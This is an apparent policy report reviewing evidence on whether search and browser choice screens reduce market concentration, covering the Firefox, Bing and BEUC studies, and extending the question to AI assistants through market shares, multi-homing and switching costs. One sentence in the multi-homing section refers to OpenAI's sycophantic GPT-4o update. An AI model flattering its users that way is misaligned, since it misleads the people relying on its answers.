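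The estimated effects appear strongest in June 2024, three months after the rules took effect, possibly because new phones took time to reach people. Chrome's losses also seemed to be shrinking by early 2025. DuckDuckGo told the CMA that the iPhone screen had increased browser diversity but had also boosted Chrome. That is plausible, because Safari is the iPhone's default and Chrome is probably the best-known alternative on the list. A choice screen on one company's device can therefore send users to another large company. Some of the listed browsers also share an engine, so users who switch may still be running much of the same software.

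Both Vasquez Duque and Decarolis et al. rely on StatCounter, which estimates market shares from visits to websites that carry its tracking code. DuckDuckGo complains that StatCounter undercounts people who use privacy-focused browsers because those browsers block this code. If so, the studies may have missed some of the gains of privacy-focused products. The undercount is unlikely to hide a large shift away from Google, though, because StatCounter would have to be missing a very large number of users.

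The evidence does not quite support Vasquez Duque's broader conclusion that forced choices typically change the behaviour of no more than 2 percent of the people who face them. The estimates measure changes in share across a whole market, and most Android users had not seen the screen. A fall of half a percentage point across all users could mean that several percent of those who saw it chose differently. Market shares also show only net changes, so people who switch from Google to Bing cancel out people who switch from Bing to Google.

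### Firefox after March 2024

The most favourable evidence for choice screens comes from Akesson and colleagues, who had access to actual counts of Firefox users. They compared the 27 EU countries with 43 others, using weekly data from January 2022 to December 2025. They measured how many copies of Firefox ran on phones and tablets each day, averaged by week.

Their main equation can be written as:

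log(daily users) = α + β × choice screen + country effect + week effect + error

The choice-screen term is 1 for EU countries after the rules took effect and 0 otherwise. The country effect accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as Firefox being more popular in Germany than in Malta. The week effect accounts for anything that changed Firefox use everywhere that week, such as a new version or a holiday. β measures the additional change in the EU after March 2024. Because the equation uses logarithms, a β of 0.468 on iOS means that Firefox had about 60 percent more daily users than it would have had without the rules.

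On Android the average gain was 6 percent, though the standard error implies a range from about 1 to 12 percent. For both systems together the average gain was 15 percent.

The gains grew over time. From the fifteenth month onwards they were 113 percent on iOS, 12 percent on Android and 26 percent overall. On iOS, Firefox was up 12 percent in the first month and 54 percent by the third, stayed between 54 and 60 percent until the tenth, and then climbed to 98 percent by the thirteenth. The second rise followed Apple's release of iOS 18.2 in December 2024, which showed a redesigned choice screen to people who still had Safari as their default. This suggests that showing the screen a second time can work about as well as the first. DuckDuckGo reports the same pattern in its own app installations.

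Akesson and colleagues attribute the gap between iOS and Android mainly to who saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing iPhone users when they opened Safari. On Android it appeared mostly on new or factory-reset devices, and only where Chrome was the default browser. Existing owners of Google's Pixel phones saw it too, but they are a small group.

The paper roughly estimates the effect on Android users who saw the screen. In a survey of 5,186 smartphone users in five European countries, 36 percent planned to buy their next phone within a year. If the same proportion saw the screen, a 12 percent gain overall implies a 33 percent gain among them. Samsung phones account for about half of Android use in the EU, and some do not have Chrome as the default. If no Samsung owner saw the screen, the implied gain is 68 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because the 12 percent gain dates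 from 15 to 22 months after the rules began, when more than a year's worth of new phones would have been in use.

Design may matter as well. Since iOS 18.2, a newly downloaded browser picked from the choice screen replaces Safari in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen. On most Android phones, Chrome stays in that row whatever the user picks. The study can't separate the effect of design from that of coverage, because Apple and Google differed in both.

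The study is also limited to Firefox, so it does not show which browsers lost users or whether smaller rivals gained any. Anything else that increased Firefox use only in the EU from March 2024, such as publicity about the new law, would look like an effect of the screen. The data come from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and two of the seven authors, Kush Amlani and Gemma Petrie, work there. Mozilla also funded an earlier project by four of the others. The paper discloses all of this, but Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* describes the team simply as "independent researchers".

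### How big is a doubling?

Firefox had very few iPhone users before its 113 percent gain. Over the four years of the study, it averaged about 0.87 million daily users on iOS in the EU and 3.93 million on Android. Those averages include the gains from the choice screens. Without the screens, Firefox would have had around 0.7 million daily users on iOS and 3.8 million on Android, if its use had otherwise stayed flat.

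Suppose that 350 million people in the EU browse the web on a mobile device. The later gains then work out as follows.

| System | Daily users without the screens | Gain | Extra daily users | Gain as a share of all mobile users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS | 0.7 million | 113% | 0.79 million | 0.23 points |
| Android | 3.8 million | 12% | 0.46 million | 0.13 points |
| **Both** | **4.5 million** | | **1.25 million** | **0.36 points** |

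Firefox's share of mobile users would have risen from about 1.3 to 1.6 percent. This is a rough estimate, because daily user counts don't measure time spent browsing and the study's percentages are averages across countries of very different sizes. But it agrees with Vasquez Duque's finding, from separate data, that Firefox gained less than half a percentage point. The two papers describe much the same event, despite their very different headlines. If all of the gain came from a leader with 60 percent of the market, the concentration index would fall by about 0.004.

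The conversion also narrows the gap between the two systems. If a third of those 350 million people use Apple devices, Firefox gained about 0.7 points among them and 0.2 points among Android users. The ratio is then about three to one, rather than the nine to one implied by the percentages, and differences in who saw the screen could explain most of the remaining gap.

Mozilla says people have chosen Firefox on a choice screen more than six million times since the rules took effect, or once every ten seconds. That is about five selections for each additional daily user in the estimate above. Some of the other people who selected Firefox probably used it already, and some will have returned to their old browser or use Firefox only occasionally. Mozilla also says retention is five times higher among people who choose Firefox on a choice screen, but doesn't give the period. Retention may be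 higher because the choice screen makes Firefox the default, whereas someone who downloads it from an app store may never change that setting.

### Is 1 percent a floor?

In its January consultation, the CMA put the switching rate from past choice screens at around 1 percent. DuckDuckGo replied that this was "a floor set by structurally deficient implementations, not a ceiling". It complained that Google had introduced the EU screens slowly and unpredictably, had shown them only once per device and had left out many Android users. It also objected that desktop Chrome asks people who install a rival's search extension whether they want to change back to Google. According to DuckDuckGo, these messages eventually cause about half of the people who install its extension to stop using it.

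DuckDuckGo's best evidence is that, in countries where it is about as well known as in the UK, its selection rate rose by about 40 percent when the Digital Markets Act screen replaced the older Android one. The figure comes from DuckDuckGo itself, which has an interest in the outcome. It is also a relative increase, so a selection rate of 1 percent would have become 1.4 percent.

The other studies partly support DuckDuckGo. Decarolis and colleagues estimate an effect of about 3 points at full coverage, and Firefox gained much more on the system where more people saw the screen. So 1 percent is probably too low for a well-designed screen that reaches everyone. But nothing in the European evidence suggests that better design alone would produce a result like Russia's. The CMA has found that in every month since April 2020, a large majority of UK users who saw the Android choice screen picked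 Google.

ICLE uses the same record to argue against imposing any screen. It argues that most people choose Google because they like it, so a repeated screen wastes their time. It estimates that a compulsory yearly screen would interrupt about 45 million satisfied users in the UK. But at the CMA's figure of 14p per showing, the total cost would be only about £6 million a year, and the CMA has since dropped the yearly screen. ICLE also points out that Google's share of searches in Europe stayed between roughly 90 and 95 percent from 2015 to 2025. That is weaker evidence than the comparisons between countries because it does not show what would have happened without the screens.

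KGI, which wants the CMA to restrict Google's payments for default status, agrees with ICLE about the facts. It told the CMA that the consensus of empirical research is that choice screens and similar remedies have failed to change market conditions in Europe on their own. Turkey is also the best evidence for restricting payments, since its remedy barred Google from using financial incentives to keep rivals off the search bar. The EU let manufacturers license Google's apps separately from late 2018, but Google could still pay them to install and promote its search engine and browser. Decarolis and colleagues saw no significant change in market shares after that reform and suspect the payments were the reason.

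## Why most people kept the leading product

Most Google users who see a choice screen pick Google because they think it is the best search engine. A screen can make switching easier and get people to pay attention, but it doesn't change their opinion of products they have never used. The best evidence comes from an American field experiment in which only 1.2 percent of Google users switched to Bing when they were required to choose. But of the people who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33 percent kept it when they could choose freely.

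### Four reasons to keep a default

People may keep a default because changing it takes too much effort, or because they never think about it. They may believe the alternatives are worse than they are. Or they may prefer the product, and would still prefer it if they knew the alternatives well. As Vasquez Duque points out, keeping a default is not necessarily a mistake, because many people would gain nothing by switching.

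Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, combine these reasons in one equation. In simplified notation, the market share of a search engine that is not the browser's default is:

share of the alternative = (1 − φ) × S(d − c)

- φ is the proportion of users who never pay attention to the setting.
- c is the cost of switching, in time and trouble.
- d is how much better users think the alternative is than the default, and is negative if they think it is worse.
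- S turns that difference into the proportion of users who would choose the alternative, given that tastes vary.

A choice screen sets φ and c to zero but doesn't change d. If most people think Bing is much worse than Google, S is small, and the screen has little effect however well it works. Using Bing can change d, because people then judge it from experience instead of what they had imagined.

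### The experiment

Allcott and colleagues recruited Americans from Prolific, an online survey platform, in March and April 2024, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which search engines they used. After dropping people who rarely searched, gave inconsistent answers or left early, the researchers had 1,461 participants, of whom 1,396 mainly used Google.

The researchers assigned these Google users at random to a small control group or to one of three treatments:

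- **Active Choice (149 people).** The survey asked which search engine they wanted as their default, told them the decision was theirs, and showed them how to set it.
- **Switch Bonus (1,059 people).** The researchers offered $1, $10 or $25 for using Bing for 14 days. Participants then made the same active choice, with no money at stake.
- **Default Change (136 people).** The researchers offered $10 for making Bing the default for two days, and gave no instructions after that.

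In the Active Choice group, Bing's share rose from 0.7 to 1.9 percent. That increase is equivalent to about two people out of 149, so judging from this result alone, the true effect could be as large as about 5 percentage points. But the result is consistent with the small effects of the European screens.

In the Switch Bonus group, 58 percent of those offered $10 switched to Bing, and 33 percent of the switchers kept it when the payments ended. People who strongly preferred Google could turn down the money, so it would be slightly unfair to compare that 33 percent with the 1.2 percent under active choice. A better comparison is Bing's share in the last week of the experiment, which was 22 percent in the Switch Bonus group, including those who refused the money, and 2.5 percent in the Active Choice group.

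In the Default Change group, 81 percent accepted the offer. The payment covered only the first two days, but a week later those who had switched still made 66 percent of their searches on Bing. That share fell to 60 percent by the end of the second week and to 46 percent by the end of the two-month experiment.

### How the researchers measure inattention

People in the Default Change group might have stayed with Bing because they came to like it or because they never got round to switching back. To separate these reasons, Allcott and colleagues compare this group with the Switch Bonus group, whose members also used Bing but then had to choose a search engine. Bing's 22 percent share in the Switch Bonus group is therefore a rough measure of how many people prefer Bing after trying it. In the Default Change group, where people were not prompted to choose, Bing's share settled at 40 percent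 after about four weeks.

A simplified calculation shows how this gives an estimate of inattention. Out of 100 people in the Default Change group, 81 switch to Bing. Suppose 22 of them want to keep it and the other 59 would rather return to Google. If 40 still use Bing a month later, 18 of the 59 who prefer Google have failed to switch back, which is 31 percent.

The researchers' full model also uses the different payments and the speed at which people left Bing. It estimates that 34 percent of users are persistently inattentive (95 percent confidence interval 20 to 41 percent) and that the rest have an 82 percent chance of considering the setting in any two-week period.

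More people tried Bing in the Default Change group, because two days is a smaller commitment than two weeks. If some of these additional people came to like Bing, the estimate that 34 percent are inattentive is too high. The experiment also lasted only two months, so it cannot distinguish people who would never switch back from people who would after six months.

In the exit survey, 38 percent of people who stayed with Bing after the default change said they wanted to keep it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort. Vasquez Duque distinguishes inattention from procrastination, in which people know they should act but put it off. The model treats both as inattention, but the distinction matters little here because a choice screen would address both.

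An active choice changes almost nothing, even though a third of users are inattentive, because inattention only affects the choices of people who would rather have something else. Few Google users think they would. If a choice screen made every inattentive Google user look at the setting, nearly all of them would pick Google.

The same comparison suggests that switching takes very little effort. If effort were keeping many people from Bing, many would have switched when they were guided through the choice. The model's estimated switching cost is less than half a cent per two weeks, when spread over the time a person uses the browser.

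### Why trying the product matters more than being asked

Before the experiment, 61 percent of Google users said that Google was a lot better than Bing, and 1.3 percent said that Bing was a lot better. The people who later accepted $10 to try Bing gave an average rating of −1.43 on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). After two weeks with Bing, their average rating had risen by 0.53, more than a third of the way to rating the two equally. Among those who then chose to keep Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

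The researchers also tested the effect of making Bing worse. For about half of the people offered $10, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page, so that the least relevant came first. These people ended up rating the relevance of Bing's links about the same as they had at the start. Google users had apparently expected Bing's results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

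However, the damage had little effect on whether people kept Bing. It reduced Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a fall of up to 9 points. This is some evidence against the theory that people stayed because they discovered how good Bing's results were. Getting used to Bing probably mattered too. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge both explanations and predict nearly the same market shares under either.

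A modest change in opinion can have a large effect because many people have only a weak preference. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31 percent. But raising the offer from $10 to $25 increased its share only from 64 to 74 percent, so a substantial minority of users strongly prefer Google. In the model, the median Chrome user would need an estimated $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after getting to know it. That 21-cent drop is enough to change the choice of many people who were close to indifferent.

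For the same reason, improving a rival product may not help if nobody tries it. In the American search case, Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Allcott and colleagues use Bing's records to estimate that access to Google's data would raise the proportion of Bing searches in which people click the top result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. In their simulation, this leaves Google's market share unchanged to the first decimal place. They call this part of their work more speculative because it relies on strong assumptions about how search engines learn.

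### What different policies would do

Allcott and colleagues used their model to simulate several policies in the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing. The table shows the main results. The concentration index is this report's own calculation from the two market shares, and the last column shows the estimated gain or loss to the average user.

| Policy | Google's share | Change | Concentration index | Gain per user per year |
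|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | | 0.80 | |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | −1.3 points | 0.78 | $0.07 |
| Choice screen in Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +0.2 points | 0.81 | $5.47 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −38.8 points | 0.50 | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen in Chrome | 74.1% | −14.8 points | 0.62 | $0.06 |

A choice screen in Chrome barely changes concentration. Adding one to Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, slightly increases concentration because more people switch from Bing to Google than from Google to Bing. In the experiment, 14 percent of Bing users switched to Google when they had to choose, though that group had only 32 people. Users still gain more than $5 a year on average from the Edge screen, because some of them get the search engine they want.

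A choice screen gives people what they already want, which limits its use against monoculture. It reduces concentration only where the leader's default is holding back people who would prefer a rival. Where a smaller company has the default, a screen can take away users that company would otherwise have kept. Hovenkamp (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, argues on theoretical grounds that letting smaller rivals hold some defaults can encourage new companies to enter the market, a benefit that compulsory choice screens would remove.

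Making Bing the default everywhere reduces concentration the most, but largely by leaving inattentive people with a product they don't want. The average loss is so high because some of them strongly prefer Google. The $73 estimate is also uncertain, because the researchers assumed that nobody values Google over Bing by more than $25 per two weeks, which was their highest offer. Raising that limit to $50 increases the estimated loss to about $110 a year.

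### A choice screen after a trial

The delayed choice screen combines the two approaches. Everyone starts with Bing, uses it for two weeks, and then has to choose. People learn what Bing is like, and inattentive users don't stay with it just because it was the default. Google loses about 15 percentage points of market share, more than ten times as much as with an ordinary choice screen in Chrome.

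Mistaken beliefs and inertia reinforce each other in keeping people on Google. In the model, Bing's share among Chrome users is 1.3 percent today. Removing inattention and switching costs raises it to 2.7 percent, and correcting people's beliefs raises it to 11.8 percent. Doing both raises it to 18 percent, a larger gain than the other two combined. Many Google users have two reasons to stay, either of which would be enough, so removing only one doesn't change their choice.

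The trial costs users almost nothing because it is short. Allcott and colleagues assume that people replace their computer every six years, so they spend two weeks out of 312 with an imposed default. This costs the average Chrome user about 54 cents a year and brings a benefit of about 61 cents a year from better choices afterwards. If people replaced their device every three years, as many do with phones, the same calculation would give a net loss of about 47 cents a year, which is still small.

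The harder problem is political, because a regulator would have to make people use a product that most of them believe is worse, and decide which company gets the two-week trial. That decision is easy in a model with one rival. With 12 products on the list, the regulator could assign them at random, but then some people would spend their trial with a poor one. The UK's proposed test-drive avoids this difficulty by letting users pick what to try, but it gives people who are sure they want Google no reason to try anything else.

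*The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, a theoretical analysis, concludes that giving the challenger a share of defaults weakens competition, raises both companies' profits and harms consumers. This is a serious objection to a permanent Bing default, but it seems less serious for a two-week trial, because Bing would keep only the users who then chose it.

### Other experiments on defaults and design

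Earlier experiments by Vasquez Duque also found that people overwhelmingly choose Google when they have to pick a search engine. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, looked up trivia questions online and could win a bonus for correct answers. Half chose their search engine, and the other half started with a default they could change.

People were more likely to use a search engine when it was the default, except for Google, according to Vasquez Duque's account for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Google gained nothing because most people chose it anyway. The effect was close to 50 percent for the other search engines and around 30 percent for weather apps, which he included because people have weaker preferences about them. The games had at most five questions for each product, so the effects may be smaller in normal use, when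 people have more reason to switch.

These results agree with Allcott and colleagues that a forced choice barely reduces Google's share, partly because people have low opinions of its rivals. In *The Anticompetitive Stickiness of Default Applications*, Vasquez Duque also reports that people rated Bing substantially higher after using it. Yahoo's rating did not clearly improve, even though Yahoo used the same search algorithm. So a trial doesn't help every product, and something other than the search results, perhaps the page design or the brand, must affect how people rate a product after trying it.

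The two sets of findings are harder to reconcile on how long the effect of a new default lasts. In 2014 Yahoo became the default search engine in Firefox in the US. Vasquez Duque compared Yahoo's market share there with its share in other countries and estimated that the deal initially added about 2 percentage points. Less than a year later, the effect was no longer statistically different from zero. Allcott and colleagues found a much more lasting effect, but they followed people for only two months. The findings may differ because people who tried Yahoo weren't impressed. Firefox users may also be unusually willing to change settings, since many had already replaced the browser that came with their computer. Either way, the Yahoo case is a reason to doubt that a delayed choice screen would keep its full effect for six years.

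BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, commissioned a test of seven designs for a search engine choice screen, described in its report *An Effective Choice Screen under the Digital Markets Act* (2023). About 1,450 people from a range of EU countries each used an interactive mock-up of one design. Across the first six designs, an average of 79 percent picked Google.

Some design changes that seemed like improvements backfired. Compared with the standard design, Google did better when the screen had no logos, gave longer descriptions of each search engine, or followed a page explaining the choice. It did worse when people had to scroll down to find Google, or when selecting a search engine opened a page of information about that engine.

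The seventh design combined the two changes that had hurt Google and moved the less popular search engines to the top. More people read about those search engines and more chose them, but Google's share of selections also rose. Some people may have looked for a name they knew when the top of the list was unfamiliar. BEUC concluded that familiarity strongly influences choices and is hard to overcome, which fits the idea that people need experience with an alternative.

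Each design had only about 200 people, so differences of less than about 8 percentage points between two designs could be due to chance. The evidence on placement is also inconsistent. Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020) reports that putting Google on the last screen made no significant difference in DuckDuckGo's tests.

BEUC sees the 79 percent as evidence that choice screens work, because Google's actual share in the EU is above 90 percent. DuckDuckGo drew a similar conclusion from its own mock-up, predicting in *Google Search Mobile Market Share Likely to Drop Around 20%* that a well-designed menu shown to all smartphone users would cut Google's mobile share by 16 to 22 percent, depending on the country. These predicted drops are far larger than any European screen has achieved, and far larger than Decarolis and colleagues estimated for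 a screen shown to every Android user.

Mock-ups probably exaggerate switching because people can tap an unfamiliar name out of curiosity and never have to use it. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) describes a more realistic simulation, in which people set up a pretend phone or computer and then chose a browser, but they still didn't have to use the browser afterward. In the Allcott experiment, the choice changed the search engine on people's own computers. Mock-ups are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting market shares.

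### Limits of the evidence

Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop computers, because parts of their experiment would not work on phones. Switching may take more effort on a phone, in which case a choice screen would remove a larger obstacle. They also studied only Google and Bing, while a real choice screen lists many more products, including some that users might like better than Bing.

The participants were people who take surveys for money. They were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults overall, and 96 percent of them used Google, compared with 82 percent of American adults. Adjusting for age, income and education did not change the main conclusions. But these adjustments cannot correct for any greater willingness among participants to switch search engines for $10, and people who refuse such offers might also be slower to come to like Bing. Three of the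 researchers have worked at Microsoft Research, one has done litigation consulting for Google, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data.

An experiment on phones could settle some of this. Kandula, Cohney and Mayer describe one in *Competition by Design*, with nine conditions on iPhones and six more on desktop computers. On the iPhones, a small program changes the default search engine automatically, so participants don't have to find the setting. After a delay, the researchers check whether people have kept the change and whether their opinion of the product has improved. The paper gives no results.

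Three of the iPhone conditions are choice screens. One lists Google, Yahoo, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, another puts Google last, and the third leaves Google out. The third is the closest to a forced trial, because people who want Google must start with another search engine and later change the settings to get it back. Another condition makes DuckDuckGo the default. If people's opinions of the alternatives improve and many keep them, the case for trials will extend to phones. If most go straight back to Google, the Allcott results may apply mainly to desktop users whom researchers paid to keep using Bing.

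## Whether users of AI assistants would behave differently

People seem to switch between AI assistants more freely than between search engines. ChatGPT became the leading assistant even though OpenAI didn't own a phone operating system, a browser or an office suite. It then lost about 30 percentage points of web traffic share in under two years, without a choice screen to help its rivals. Defaults probably matter less for assistants than for search, so a choice screen would have less effect. Because ChatGPT is rarely the default, a choice screen on Google's products could also bring more users to the market leader.

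### Current market shares

ChatGPT leads on every measure, but its share ranges from 46 to 81 percent depending on what the source counts. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses estimates of website visits from the analytics company Similarweb. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* gives end-of-May figures from Sensor Tower, another analytics company, which counts people who used an assistant's website or app. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports Graphite's count of website and app sessions across six chatbots. Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and defined a person's main assistant as the one that handles most of their tasks.

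| What the source counts | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, worldwide (Momentic) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Website and app users, worldwide (PYMNTS) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website and app sessions (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | Over 81% | | |
| Main assistant, US users (Zou) | June 2026 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% |

The gap between 46 and 81 percent probably comes from how often people use each assistant. Sensor Tower counts each monthly user once, however often they open ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May and 61 billion sessions in September, or about 56 per user. The other five chatbots in Graphite's estimate had roughly 15 billion sessions in total. Digital Applied (2026) estimates that Gemini has about 662 million users and Claude 245 million, so even if those two accounted for all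 15 billion sessions, that would be only about 16 per user. This comparison is rough because it mixes two companies' estimates from different months.

Counts of website visits leave out app use, including much of Gemini's use on Android phones. Google announced in August that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. That figure excludes AI Mode in Google Search, which has more than a billion of its own (林, 2026, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, which is a stricter measure because someone who opens an app only once a month still counts as a monthly user.

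Sessions are the most useful measure of exposure to correlated failure, because someone who asks ChatGPT for advice every day is more exposed to its flaws than someone who tried it once this month. ChatGPT's share of sessions is much higher than its 46 percent share of users, though counting Google's AI answers in search would lower the session share.

### Two years without a choice screen

In December 2024, ChatGPT had 87.2 percent of visits to AI chatbot websites and Gemini had 5.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*. By October 2026, Similarweb put ChatGPT at 55.7 percent, Gemini at 24.2 percent and Claude at 11.5 percent, as 林 reports. The concentration index roughly halved, while no regulator in the UK, EU or US had required a choice screen for assistants. This change was far larger than any that a choice screen has produced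 in search.

ChatGPT's visits fell only slightly, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, while total visits to the seven assistants that Momentic tracks grew by 27 percent. Rivals gained share mainly by attracting new use, which is easier than getting settled users to leave, so shares may move more slowly once the market stops growing. ChatGPT's share has also recovered a little from its low of 53.7 percent in May.

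Some users do leave an assistant, often because of a particular event. The American Bazaar reports that many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense.

It is too early to say whether regulation has made any difference. The European Commission announced its Android decision only in July. In September, ChatGPT's share of visits within the EU ranged from 43.5 percent in Italy to 62.6 percent in Germany. The gap was about as large between Mexico, at 47.1 percent, and the UK, at 68.2 percent, which are both outside the EU.

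### What a default is worth

Google, Microsoft and Meta can each put their assistants in front of a huge number of people. Phone makers can ship Android phones with Gemini as the default, Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows and its office software, and Meta AI is available in WhatsApp, which has about 3 billion users. Zou's survey shows how many Americans who use AI had used each assistant in the past month, and how many relied on it most. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

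| Assistant | Used in past month | Main assistant | Main users as a share of all its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

Built-in placement seems to get people to try an assistant without making them rely on it. Copilot and Claude had about the same number of users, but more of Claude's users made it their main assistant. However, Perplexity, which has no comparable distribution, was the main assistant for only about 5 percent of its users, so Copilot's low figure doesn't prove that placement is useless. Without placement, far fewer people might use Copilot. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found in February that 17 percent of American adults had used Copilot and 14 percent had used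 Meta AI, compared with 6 percent for Claude.

Defaults may influence people less when they use AI assistants than when they use search engines. People can type a query into a browser's address bar without thinking about which company will answer it, but someone who wants ChatGPT usually taps its icon, and so chooses the product each time.

Voice commands and the home button open a phone's default assistant, much as a browser's address bar uses its default search engine. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that among people who had used a phone's built-in assistant, 40 percent had used ChatGPT, 40 percent Gemini and 37 percent Google Assistant. It attributes the even split to many people using whichever assistant their phone offers. Google plans to replace Google Assistant with Gemini, which would move those users to Gemini.

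The French competition regulator considered these advantages in an opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026). It concluded that companies can enter the market fairly easily by using someone else's model, but that expanding is harder because large technology companies control many of the routes to users. It also acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic had become major competitors without those routes. OpenAI benefited from being first, and assistants don't seem to have the direct network effects of a messaging service, where people gain immediately when a friend joins.

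### Who would gain from a choice screen

If Google's products showed a choice screen, most people who chose a rival to Gemini would probably choose ChatGPT. In search, rivals gained more where people already knew them, and nearly all of Zou's respondents had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 79 percent for Claude and 47 percent for Perplexity. In the UK, ChatGPT received 68.2 percent of visits to assistant websites in September, Gemini 14.3 percent and Claude 13.0 percent. If people who chose a rival to Gemini split in the same proportions, about 80 in 100 would choose ChatGPT and 15 would choose Claude.

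The CMA's proposed screen covers search, which Google dominates, so a move to ChatGPT there would reduce concentration in search but might not make the UK less dependent on one model. Many of the people who picked ChatGPT would already use it for advice, so they would go from getting answers from two companies to getting most of them from one.

A choice screen for the home button would move users from Gemini, the second-largest assistant, mostly to ChatGPT, the largest. A screen for Copilot in Windows would have a similar effect, as the simulated search screen did in Microsoft's Edge browser. Most ChatGPT users don't have it as their operating system's default, so there is no obvious place for a screen that would encourage them to leave.

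### Using more than one assistant

Most people have tried more than one assistant, but far fewer use more than one regularly. In Zou's survey, four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 percent named different main assistants for different kinds of task. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports much less use of multiple assistants. Among Americans who opened a chatbot app at least five times in a month between April and June, 86 percent used only one app that often, 11 percent used two and 3 percent used three or more. These figures cover only apps, so someone who uses the ChatGPT app on a phone and Claude's website at work would be counted as using only one assistant.

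Surveys that ask about longer periods find more people using more than one assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82 percent of respondents had used at least two in six months, but it recruited them mainly from technology communities on Reddit. *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), a survey by the company Inflection AI, found that respondents had used an average of 4.2 chatbots, but the median respondent used one daily.

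Multi-homing, or using more than one assistant, weakens the default effect because people with two assistants on their phone can ignore whichever one the home button opens. It also makes people less dependent on a single model. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, someone who already used Claude could have moved their conversations there the same day.

Some people also use a second assistant to check the first. In the interview study *One Is Not Enough* (2026), four participants described comparing assistants when they needed reliable information. One pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, asked it to find supporting evidence, and took the evidence back to ChatGPT.

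But the 43 percent in Zou's survey were dividing their tasks between assistants, which is different from checking one assistant's answers against another's. Someone who uses Claude for programming and ChatGPT for medical questions still relies on ChatGPT alone for medical answers. Dividing tasks limits how much of their life a flaw in one model can affect, but it doesn't help them notice the flaw.

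Multi-homing may also do little to reduce the number of people who use the leading models. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD AI team's analysis of web traffic, reports that people who use smaller chatbots almost always use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as well.

### Memory, connected accounts and subscriptions

Several things discourage users from switching AI assistants that hardly exist in search. The first is memory, since an assistant that keeps a record of past conversations can give answers better suited to the user, who may lose that record by switching. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* avoided replacing Gemini for his hobbies because, he said, "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds".

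A user's history with their current assistant makes a choice screen less effective. Many people in the search experiment liked Bing more than they had expected, but a new assistant may be worse for a user at first because it has none of their history. A two-week trial might not be long enough to rebuild it.

Companies have started to offer tools that import a user's information from another assistant. With the one Anthropic promoted in March 2026, the user gives their old assistant a prompt written by Anthropic, then pastes the answer into Claude. Google offers something similar for Gemini. The Autorité de la concurrence thinks these tools are useful but limited, because developers offer them voluntarily and could block transfers to a rival. They also move information only once, so they don't help someone who wants to use two assistants side by side. The regulator recommended making it possible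 to switch assistants without a significant loss of information or functions. It also called for vigilance over whether people can in practice select and use rivals to built-in assistants, but its six recommendations did not include a choice screen.

Connected accounts are another reason to stay with a built-in assistant. Companies told the French regulator that a built-in assistant often has more direct access to a user's documents, calendar and messages than an outside one. Google says Gemini can carry out tasks across more than 40 apps on Android phones, according to 林. The EU's Android decision is meant to give other assistants similar access.

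Subscriptions matter for a sizeable minority of users. In Zou's survey, 34 percent of Claude's users, 32 percent of ChatGPT's and 18 percent of Gemini's had a paid plan. Only 28 percent of Copilot users with a paid plan had bought it themselves. Employers or schools paid for the others, and a choice screen on an employee's phone won't change what the employer buys.

Awan and colleagues concluded that switching costs are negligible, which may be true of enthusiasts who already use three assistants. Apptopia's evidence suggests that most people add a new assistant without giving up the old one. In three of the four groups it studied, people who downloaded a rival's app then spent more time in their original app. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude. They spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. That figure measures time per day of use, so it doesn't capture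 days when they didn't open ChatGPT.

### Japan's choice screen

Japan already has a search choice screen that includes an AI company. Its Mobile Software Competition Act took effect on 18 December 2025 and requires Google to show the screen on Android phones. The user's choice sets the search engine for the home screen search box and Chrome's default, and installs the provider's app (Google, *About the choice screen*, 2025). Chrome users on iPhones see a screen too. Google planned to show the Android screen on existing phones as well as new ones (Google, *The choice screens*, 2025), so it should reach people faster than the UK version would.

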